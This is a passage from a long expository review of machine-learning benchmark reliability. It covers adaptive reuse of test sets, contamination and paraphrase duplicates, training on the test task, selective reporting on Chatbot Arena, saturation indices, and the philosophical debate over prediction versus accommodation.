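The formal guarantee for the short messages is much weaker than these results. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a validation set of 5,000 items, the bound for a 32-token message is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, including gibberish. The evidence comes from the successful reproductions rather than from the bound.

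They also tried to make the explanation fail by giving explorers the validation items and telling them to maximize the validation score at all costs. Some explorers then trained on those items. At 38 of 102 recorded points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the untouched test set. Reproducers with messages of up to 128 tokens failed to match any of the 38 inflated results, and also fell short at 6 of the other 64 points. Failure to reproduce a result from a short message could therefore be a warning sign, although this was an easy case because the overfitting was blatant.

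The argument has an important gap because Arora and Zhang's referee must know nothing that came from the test set, whereas a language model has been trained on years of research on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A few tokens may therefore draw on knowledge that people gained by reusing those tests. Bertran and colleagues barred the agents from using pretrained models on tasks where the training data might overlap with the test, and they note that datasets collected after the agents' own training would settle the question better.

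### Attention only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt suggested another reason why benchmarks have worked well in practice. If researchers use a test set only to check whether a new system is well ahead of the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, they are in effect following the Ladder's rules without knowing it.

Bertran and colleagues found that agents, at least, can work this way. In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, over up to 50 attempts, it did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw full scores. Limiting the feedback also makes it possible to bound the error, because 50 attempts with at most seven records allow only about 14 million possible histories before the seventh record. On the five classification tasks, the resulting 95% margins of error were between 0.6 and 2.5 points,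 and the actual gaps between validation and test scores were at most 1.9 points.

This shows that agents don't need detailed scores to make progress, but not that human researchers ignore them. It also depends on everyone agreeing which system is best, which they may not when a benchmark publishes separate results for coding, mathematics, safety and other criteria, as many now do.

### Several ways to be best

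*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose developers submit three systems to a benchmark with a coding task and a law task. System A gets 90% on coding and 10% on law, system B gets 60% on both, and system C gets 10% on coding and 90% on law. If only the average counts, B sets a record and C does not, so the Ladder would publish no new score for C. But C is the best system so far for a user who cares mainly about law. A leaderboard that serves every user has to publish something about all three.

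With one criterion and a fixed step size, the number of clear records is limited. With several criteria, a system can set a record under one way of weighting them and not under others, and the number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Each record reveals a little more about the test items. Let $n_\star$ be the number of items that a benchmark with $d$ criteria needs in the worst case to report the best score accurately, for every possible weighting, over $k$ adaptive submissions. For a fixed, sufficiently small error and failure probability, and some constant $C$, Allouah and Duchi prove that

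$$n_\star \text{ is of order } \begin{cases}\log k & \text{for any fixed } d,\\ \sqrt{k} & \text{if } d \ge C\log k.\end{cases}$$

Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by about 32. Publishing only the name of the best system does not avoid the $\sqrt{k}$ growth. Limiting which comparisons users can make helps a great deal. If they can compare systems on one criterion at a time but cannot mix criteria freely, growth reaches $\sqrt{k}$ only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

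Allouah and Duchi also designed a Frontier Ladder for several criteria. It keeps a new result only if that result clearly improves on the earlier ones under at least one weighting of the criteria, and it adds random noise to what it publishes. The method preserves the logarithmic growth for a fixed number of criteria, but the number of items needed rises steeply with each added criterion.

To see whether the problem could arise on real data, they attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. For each benchmark, they chose two existing models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each with a random rule for choosing which model would answer each item. They submitted the routers, kept the rules that did well, and combined those by majority vote into a final router, much as in the guessing attack. They made 2,048 submissions to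 LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other three benchmarks.

The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. With overall feedback, it saw a router's average score only when that score set a new record. With task-level feedback, it saw a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A "false winner" is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused items but not on fresh ones.

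| Benchmark | Score gap, overall feedback | Score gap, task-level feedback | False winners, overall feedback | False winners, task-level feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61.2% | 100% |

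The score gap is the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of the largest difference during an attack between the published best score and the best score on fresh items. No final router came first on fresh items in any trial, so reuse corrupted the ranking as well as the scores in these trials. This happened even though the systems were similar. On HELM Capabilities, the two chosen models' scores differed by only 0.15 per item on average, and those of any two random routers differed by about half as much.

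Overall feedback alone produced false winners in more than half of the trials on three of the four benchmarks, but it included every new best score, however small the gain. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56% to 8.4% with overall feedback, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task-level feedback. This supports Blum and Hardt's explanation for benchmarks with a single score, but the explanation is much weaker for benchmarks with several scores. Requiring a larger improvement prevents more false winners but also hides real improvements.

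The attacks had some advantages that a developer would lack. The reused part of each benchmark was small, from 204 items for LiveBench to 2,721 for HELM Lite, and small tests are easier to exploit. Few leaderboards would accept 32,768 submissions from one team. The final router also depends on which of thousands of random rules survived, so it lacks the short description that ordinary strategies seem to have.

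Allouah and Duchi say they have demonstrated a vulnerability, but they leave open how often it arises in ordinary development. Real leaderboards often publish more than their attacker saw, including every system's score on every task, and developers can use those scores to decide what to improve. The good results from ImageNet and Kaggle come mostly from competitions with a single score, so they do not settle the question for language models. Allouah and Duchi suggest finding out which comparisons guide the development of later models, then checking whether the gains persist on fresh items.

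## Training towards a test and choosing which scores to report

Developers can raise a score without learning anything from earlier results. They can train a system on the test items, on paraphrases of them or on other tasks of the same kind. They can also test many versions and publish only the best result. These practices are possible even if the organizer keeps the test set hidden and runs the test correctly. Each one undermines different claims based on the score.

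| What the developer does | Absolute score | Rank | Claimed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the test items | Higher than on fresh items | Wrong if some systems saw more items than others | Unsupported where the system recalls answers |
| Trains on paraphrases of the items | Can be about right for fresh items in the same style | Can be right for this benchmark and wrong for related ones | Overstated, because the gains mostly stay within the benchmark |
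| Trains on the same kind of task | Correct | Correct for the systems as they are, misleading about the methods behind them | Real for that kind of task, doubtful for anything broader |
| Publishes the best of many versions | Too high by the luck of the best version | Wrong if rivals tested fewer versions | Overstated, and tilted toward whatever the test rewards |

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when central banks were trying to steer the economy through the money supply. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes this and the more familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For benchmarks, the regularity is that better systems get higher scores.

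The familiar version goes further than Goodhart did. He described a tendency, and a small model shows what its strength depends on. Suppose a system's score is

$$X = A + T,$$

where $A$ is its ability and $T$ is skill that helps only on this test, such as familiarity with its format. Suppose also that the two vary independently across systems, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_T$. Then the correlation between score and ability is

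$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_T^2}}.$$

Suppose a system's test score is the sum of $A$, the ability the test is meant to measure, and $T$, an independent component specific to that test. If $A$ and $T$ are normally distributed across systems, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_T$, the probability that the test ranks two randomly chosen systems in the right order of ability is $1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\sigma_T/\sigma_A)$. Training toward the test raises $T$ but does not change $A$.

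| Situation | $\sigma_A$ | $\sigma_T$ | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training toward the test | 10 points | 3 points | 0.96 | 91% |
| Every system gains 10 points | 10 points | 3 points | 0.96 | 91% |
| Systems gain 10 points on average, some far more than others | 10 points | 10 points | 0.71 | 75% |
| The same, among systems of similar ability | 3 points | 10 points | 0.29 | 59% |

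The correlation falls only when some developers prepare for the test more than others, and it falls most among close rivals, whose ranking people most want to know.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* lists Goodhart's law among the standard objections to benchmarks. The stable rankings on ImageNet are consistent with this law, because test-specific skill probably varied little among systems that had all trained on the same images. Language models don't all train on the same data, so their test-specific skill can vary more.

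### Fresh copies of a test

Researchers can measure how much memorized items inflate a score by writing new items that closely match the old ones. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, the school math test. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The team matched them to the originals in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them.

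Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a consistent drop. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original problems also tended to drop further, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. For a model that gets 80% right, chance alone can produce a difference of about three points between tests of this size, which could explain the small drops but not the largest ones.

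Those models are long out of date. A newer project, MathArena, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Balunović and colleagues reported in 2025 that models showed strong signs of having seen the 2024 problems of AIME, the American competition mentioned earlier. The best models still did very well on competitions too recent for them to have seen, so contamination had inflated some scores but did not account for the best models' ability. Unsolved problems are the extreme case of new test problems, because they have no published solution to memorize.

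However, a fresh copy resembles the original test by design, so any training that helps with items of that style raises scores on both, and comparing the scores won't reveal that training.

### Paraphrases of test items

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ from a test item in wording but teach a system how to solve it. One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that did the same job with different code.

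The search covered Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. It included all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the much larger first-stage data. A program retrieved the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. In a check against human labels, the language model missed duplicates more often than it flagged false ones, so the true share for CodeForces is probably higher.

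These figures are less worrying than they sound. Flattening a list, for example, is a standard exercise, and a programmer who has done it before is not cheating when it comes up in a test. Whether such duplicates distort a score depends on what a model learns from them. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and then testing it on both halves.

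The clearest results came from MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Training on duplicates of half the items raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact copies or rewritten versions. Training on examples that were only similar to MuSR items hardly helped. The model also didn't improve on TrueDetective, a related set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the model improves on the benchmark's own style of item and little else.

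On MBPP, rewritten duplicates added 7 points on the unseen half and only 2 on the seen half, while exact copies added 9 points on the unseen half and 17 on the seen half. The comparison with related benchmarks is the weakest part of the study. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so those puzzles may have been too hard for it to show any improvement.

Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at what they consider a natural rate, 4 duplicates of a given test item per 10,000 training examples. Scores on unseen items rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. However, the rate came from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, and the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows that this much exposure can raise scores, but not that MuSR scores are inflated by ten points in practice.

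When seen and unseen items improve equally, the score remains a good estimate of the expected score. But it is no longer a valid measure of the ability the benchmark was meant to test, and neither a fresh copy of the benchmark nor a larger test set would reveal this.

### Training on the same kind of task

Developers can prepare a model for a test without using anything that resembles a particular test item. They can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose data sources by checking which give better benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it misconduct, since developers are supposed to make models good at tasks.

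They compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so they divided the models into those trained before and after November of that year. Because models trained with more computation tend to score higher, they estimated the advantage of the newer ones with the equation

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

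Here $C$ is the computation used in the main training phase, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above the guessing rate $r$, and $\epsilon$ is random error. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then they gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot and newer ones much less, and the remaining difference between them was small and not statistically significant. They also gave the extra training to only some of the older models, which gained an advantage over the rest much like the one newer models had shown. This advantage disappeared once all the older models had the same training.

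Changing the format of the questions showed that the newer models were better at multiple choice, not more knowledgeable for the same amount of computation. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on them in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large advantage. When the researchers put MMLU into the continuation format, the newer models lost their advantage on it. This is also evidence against memorized MMLU questions being the main explanation, because a model that had memorized the answers should have kept some advantage in the other format.

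Preparing the models equally also changed their ranks. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, with a maximum of 21, and by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU, with a maximum of 16. With equal preparation, the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy at each level of computation was about a sixth of what it had appeared to be.

The case for the adjustment is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Few people need a system good at picking from four options, so that skill belongs in $T$. But training on 600,000 math problems improves mathematical ability as well as test technique, and that ability is useful to someone who wants help with school math. Much of what the adjustment removes from GSM8K scores may therefore be ability.

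Equal preparation shows how much models can do after the same training, so it suits a researcher comparing two ways of building models. A customer choosing between finished products needs unadjusted scores on tasks like their own. Equal preparation also misses other kinds of progress, such as lower running costs. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion for similar training computation, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

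Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training is expensive and that suitable data may not exist, or may belong to a company that won't share it. The evaluator must also be able to train the models, and outsiders usually can't do this to the same extent with commercial systems. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, but developers still train on the test task, often openly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for AI agents and a careful search for overlap with benchmarks that include Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line. Such a search can rule out copied items, but not practice at the same kind of work, which was the purpose of the training.

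### The best of many versions

A company can also gain by testing many versions of a model and publishing the result of only one. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends on the difference between their scores:

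$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\beta_j-\beta_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points to winning 51.6%.

Singh and colleagues collected records of about two million votes and sampled the site themselves from January to March 2025. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased models under anonymous names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that competing there had prompted the study.

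If $N$ equally good versions get scores with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest score will on average exceed the true value by $m_N\sigma$. For normally distributed scores, $m_N$ is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. The argument is about the size of $\sigma$, since nobody disputes that picking the highest-scoring version raises the reported score.

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much a developer gains by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score. Their estimates are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. That criticism is fair, and the simulation shows only the direction of the effect. Arena calculates that the gain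 is about 11 points after fifty tests with 3,000 votes and that it shrinks as new votes arrive.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company can still benefit from that noise by reporting only the higher score. The margins imply a standard deviation of about 11 points for each score. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points above their true level on average. More votes would reduce the noise, which largely explains why Arena's estimate of the gain is lower.

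However, the versions that companies test are not identical. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests, and these scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one of them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. Its operators also wrote on X, according to The Decoder, that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Choosing a model that voters prefer doesn't make its Arena score wrong, but it does make the score a worse guide to qualities that voters don't notice. This effect can be much larger for a company that tries 27 versions than for one that tries a single version.

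Access to the site's data could have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing 0% to 70% Arena data, and the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn the style of the test, but not how much this would raise their Arena scores.

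Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how much data open models receive, mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models that people can download but whose makers reveal less about them. These add up to 38.6%, close to the 40.9% in Arena's reply.

The version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was also not the one that people could download. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reposted, Arena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena first responded to Singh and colleagues by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this missed the paper's point. The published score is still biased if the company chose which model to release by comparing scores.

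Arena has since changed its rules. From May 2025, LMArena (2025), as it was then called, marked a model's score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The score stayed provisional until users had cast 2,000 new votes after the release. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard. The rules Arena (2026) updated in April require companies to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes a model if they differ.

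These rules deal well with substituted models but less well with selection. A company can test ten versions without the label. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, about 7 points of an 11-point bias remain. Counting only the new votes would remove it. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private versions and for every score to be published. Readers could then at least correct for the number of attempts, as in the severity calculation for the best of twenty systems.

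### Filters, detectors and canary strings

Developers who want to avoid contamination usually search their training data for text that also occurs in the test. OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues applied these and other published filters to the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of those for MBPP. These figures somewhat understate how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and probably removed many obvious copies. Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers have since removed these copies.

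Comparing meanings finds more overlap but takes more computation. The search for overlap in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* had to cover about five million pairs of training and test tasks, which is manageable. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight powerful processors just to prepare 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of the data from Olmo's main training phase. Some leaks would not show up in any comparison of texts. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tempts AI agents with shortcuts, mentions examples from the same source appearing in both the training and test data, and repeated use of the same hidden test set.

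Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they look in the model's answers for signs that it has memorized test questions. One method is to hide an option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 filled in the hidden option correctly for 57% of the MMLU questions tested. A model that reproduces an unusual wrong option has almost certainly seen the question, but some options are easy to guess. Failure is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the question, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

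A canary string is a long random code that benchmark creators put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and discard any document that contains it, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. The method fails if a developer doesn't search, or if someone copies or paraphrases an item elsewhere without the code. BIG-Bench, the source of the tasks in Kearns's analysis, carried a canary string, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the benchmark had got into GPT-4's training data.

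### Secret and renewed items

Organizers can avoid most of these difficulties by never publishing the items. Wohnig and colleagues want AI tests to work like supervised exams, with secret questions, a sealed environment where every model runs under the same conditions, and a record of all the answers. The sealed environment matters because many commercial models run only on their developer's computers, so anyone who tests them has to send the questions there, and the items may no longer be secret after their first use. Singh and colleagues note that companies that host their own models receive every prompt those models get on Chatbot Arena.

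Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could discover the faulty tasks in SWE-bench because the tasks were public. Wohnig and colleagues, who favor secret items, accept that private benchmarks give a great deal of power to whoever runs them, since nobody else can check the choice of items or the scoring. They propose retiring a fixed share of the items in every round and publishing those for inspection, so that reviewers can find faults, though only after the items have been retired.

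Regularly adding new questions to a benchmark, as LiveBench does every month, limits memorization even when questions leak. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, recommends public funding for such benchmarks, to be run by organizations outside the leading AI companies. But new questions in a familiar style don't stop developers from training on that style, and the way organizers choose new questions can itself introduce bias.

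Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from which the organizers removed any that at least one of five chosen models could answer. Suppose two models can each solve half of all questions, but not the same half. If the organizers drop every question the first model can solve, it scores zero while the second still solves some, although the two are equally good. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds when organizers keep collecting questions that the current models fail.

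### Why private benchmarks also saturate

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that private ones were about as saturated as public ones, which seems to cast doubt on the value of keeping benchmarks secret. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart and are near the highest that seems achievable.

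Their index uses the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of items $n$:

$$I = e^{-R^2},\qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}.$$

The saturation index is close to 1 when the five best models are nearly tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less saturated than others of similar age, but neither secret items nor open-ended answers made a clear difference.

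The index uses a standard error formula that divides by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the usual $n$, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. It therefore treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. If the best model scored 90% on such a test and the fifth-best 86%, the gap would be almost nine ordinary standard errors, yet the index would be 0.47, which counts as moderate saturation. Using $n$ hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same category, so the claim that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on the choice of formula. The formula also partly produces the finding that larger tests are less saturated, because the index falls as $n$ rises if the scores stay the same.

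The evidence about secrecy is thin because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, it would not have met the usual standard for statistical significance. With 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time. The study also compares benchmarks at one point in time and does not track how fast each became saturated.

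A benchmark can saturate without its scores being inflated. Organizers keep items secret so that a high score has to come from skill rather than memory. If all the leading models learn to do a task, their scores will bunch together near the top whether or not the items are public. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation is then a sign of success. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated if some models have memorized more of it than others, which spreads out their scores.

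Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt to a fixed type of test even when they never see the items. The findings of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make this plausible, but Akhtar and colleagues' study can't distinguish such adaptation from real improvement, and the rise in saturation with age was not statistically significant when they compared age groups directly. Secrecy would be better tested by running the same models on public and secret items from the same source, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM8K and GSM1k. If secrecy works, models with contaminated training data should do worse on the secret items than on the public ones, even if the best models are tied on both.

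## Whether data used for tuning can also count as evidence

Nearly every developer looks at benchmark scores while building a system. If scores stopped being evidence once someone had used them for tuning, few published scores would count. Yet a high score seems less impressive when the developer has worked toward it for months than when nobody had that test in mind.

Philosophers of science treat this as a question about accommodation and prediction. A theory accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the example of Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers knew about the shift long before Einstein published general relativity. By the usual account, though, Einstein did not use it to construct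 the theory, so the theory counts as predicting the shift, and the evidence is said to have use-novelty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921, John Maynard Keynes suggested that prediction looks special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it. He thought the extra support comes from those grounds, not from the timing.

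### The argument against using data twice

The simplest case against counting the same data twice has four steps:

1. The author adjusted the theory until it fit the data.
2. The theory would therefore have fit whatever the data had turned out to be.
3. If a theory would have fit any data, its fit with the actual data does not support it.
4. So the data do not support the theory.

The philosopher Ronald Giere defended a version of this argument in the 1980s. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn that contains an unknown mixture of black and white tickets. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, gets 300 black ones and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The conclusion comes from the data, and the data support it very well. Step 2 fails because the claim "about 30%" would not have fit a draw of 600 black tickets.

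John Worrall, the best-known defender of use-novelty, has a more careful position that allows for this. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) quotes a 2010 passage in which he accepts that data can support the specific theory built from them, but not the general framework within which it was built. The 300 black tickets support the figure of 30%, but not the assumption that the draws were random, because some percentage would have fit whatever the number of black tickets.

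For Worrall, how well a result supports a theory depends on whether it follows from the theory's central idea or needs a special adjustment. Planets sometimes appear to stop and move backward across the sky. Worrall's *Theory Change in Science* counts this as strong support for Copernicus, although people had seen it since antiquity. If the Earth is a moving planet, the backward motion has to appear whenever the Earth overtakes another planet or another planet overtakes it.

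Worrall's rule separates two claims that AI developers often confuse. A developer who tries ten learning rates and keeps the one with the best score has some evidence that this setting is better than the other nine. But the scores are no evidence that the training method is good if one of the ten settings was bound to come first even if the method was bad.

### The Bayesian reply

Steele and Werndl reject the rule even for general frameworks. On the Bayesian account of evidence, data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first. A family of models, such as all straight lines, contains many specific versions, so its probability for the data is an average over them. For a family $L$ with versions $L_{a,b}$ and data $E$,

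$$P(E\mid L)=\sum_{a,b}P(E\mid L_{a,b})\,P(L_{a,b}\mid L),$$

where $P(L_{a,b}\mid L)$ is how plausible each version was before anyone saw the data.

Their example compares straight lines, $y = at + b$, with curves of the form $y = at^2 + b$, where $a$ and $b$ can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose three measurements at $t = 1, 2, 3$ give 3, 5 and 7, with a standard error of 1, and that all 16 versions of each family were equally plausible beforehand. The line $y = 2t + 1$ then gets 57% of the probability among the straight lines. The data also favor straight lines over the curves by about 250 to 1, because even the best curve fits poorly. The same three measurements are therefore used both to set the parameters and to support the straight-line family. Step 2 of the argument is false here too, since no straight line would have fit 3, 5 and 15.

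Worrall replies that in such cases two measurements are enough to fix $a$ and $b$, so the third is a genuine test and nobody has used any data twice. Steele and Werndl object that this division throws away information, because all three measurements help to set the parameters and bear on the family of straight lines. In this example the disagreement is mostly about how to describe the role of each measurement. Both sides can accept that the measurements support the family, and both can explain this by the fact that it might have failed to fit them.

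Climate scientists use the same data for tuning and as evidence. Steele and Werndl describe a 2002 study in which Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that included only human influences on the climate with models that also included natural ones, such as changes in the sun. Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to estimate how strongly aerosols, small particles that mostly cool the planet, had offset the warming. The models that fit best all included natural influences, so the same temperature record was also evidence for including them.

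The Bayesian calculation starts from how plausible each family was before anyone saw the data. People seldom know this, because scientists usually choose the families with the data in mind. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who finds an expensive earring at a crime scene and names a rich guest as the most likely suspect. The earring is already the reason for suspecting her, so counting it again would be a mistake. They suggest estimating what people would have believed without the evidence, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this.

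Judging a family of models on its own, rather than against a named rival, also requires knowing how probable the data would be if none of the listed models were adequate. Nobody can calculate this for models that nobody has thought of. Steele and Werndl accept that strong claims about climate models may therefore be unjustified. They add that holding back part of the past record would not help, because it would not supply the missing alternatives.

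Mayo, whose measure of severity appeared earlier, disagrees with both sides. In a 2011 post on the blog Error Statistics, she argues that use-novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. If someone steps on a scale after a trip and concludes that they have gained weight, the reading is good evidence even though they drew the conclusion from it. But someone who searches through many factors and reports only the strongest correlation has probably found nothing. The two procedures differ in how likely they were to lead to a false conclusion. A standard Bayesian calculation ignores the search unless the search changes the prior probabilities, which is a serious weakness when a company may have tested 27 versions of a model.

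### Prediction as protection against overfitting

Patrick Maher devised a thought experiment that makes prediction look clearly superior to fitting known results. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 prove correct. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses is about one in $6\times10^{29}$, so the second person must have some reliable method, whereas the first needed none to recite known results.

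On this view, prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory trustworthy. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify the danger as overfitting, or fitting accidental features of the data that will not recur. They propose that accommodation is bad only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Successfully predicting new data is evidence that a theory did not merely fit accidents, but there are other safeguards.

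One is to subtract a penalty for flexibility. The criterion of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates how well a fitted family will predict new data from the same source by

$$\ln P(E\mid \text{best version}) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. The straight lines and the curves in the example above have two each, so the penalty makes no difference between them. A family with three adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any three points. It would tie with the straight lines on fit and lose by one point on the penalty. Another safeguard is cross-validation, in which a researcher repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, concede that this method preserves part of the intuition behind use-novelty.

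Hitchcock and Sober's position agrees well with the stable rankings on ImageNet, which a strict ban on double use would have ruled out as evidence. But the usual link between flexibility and overfitting does not hold for every neural network. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model matches even the noise in its training data and still does well on new data. Researchers can find out whether a particular network overfits in this way by testing it on new data, but not by counting its parameters.

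A method that avoids fitting noise can still go wrong if all the available data share the same limitation. Holding back some of the data for testing does not help, because that part has the limitation too. Climate science has this problem, since the Earth has only one recorded history.

### How scientists tune a climate model

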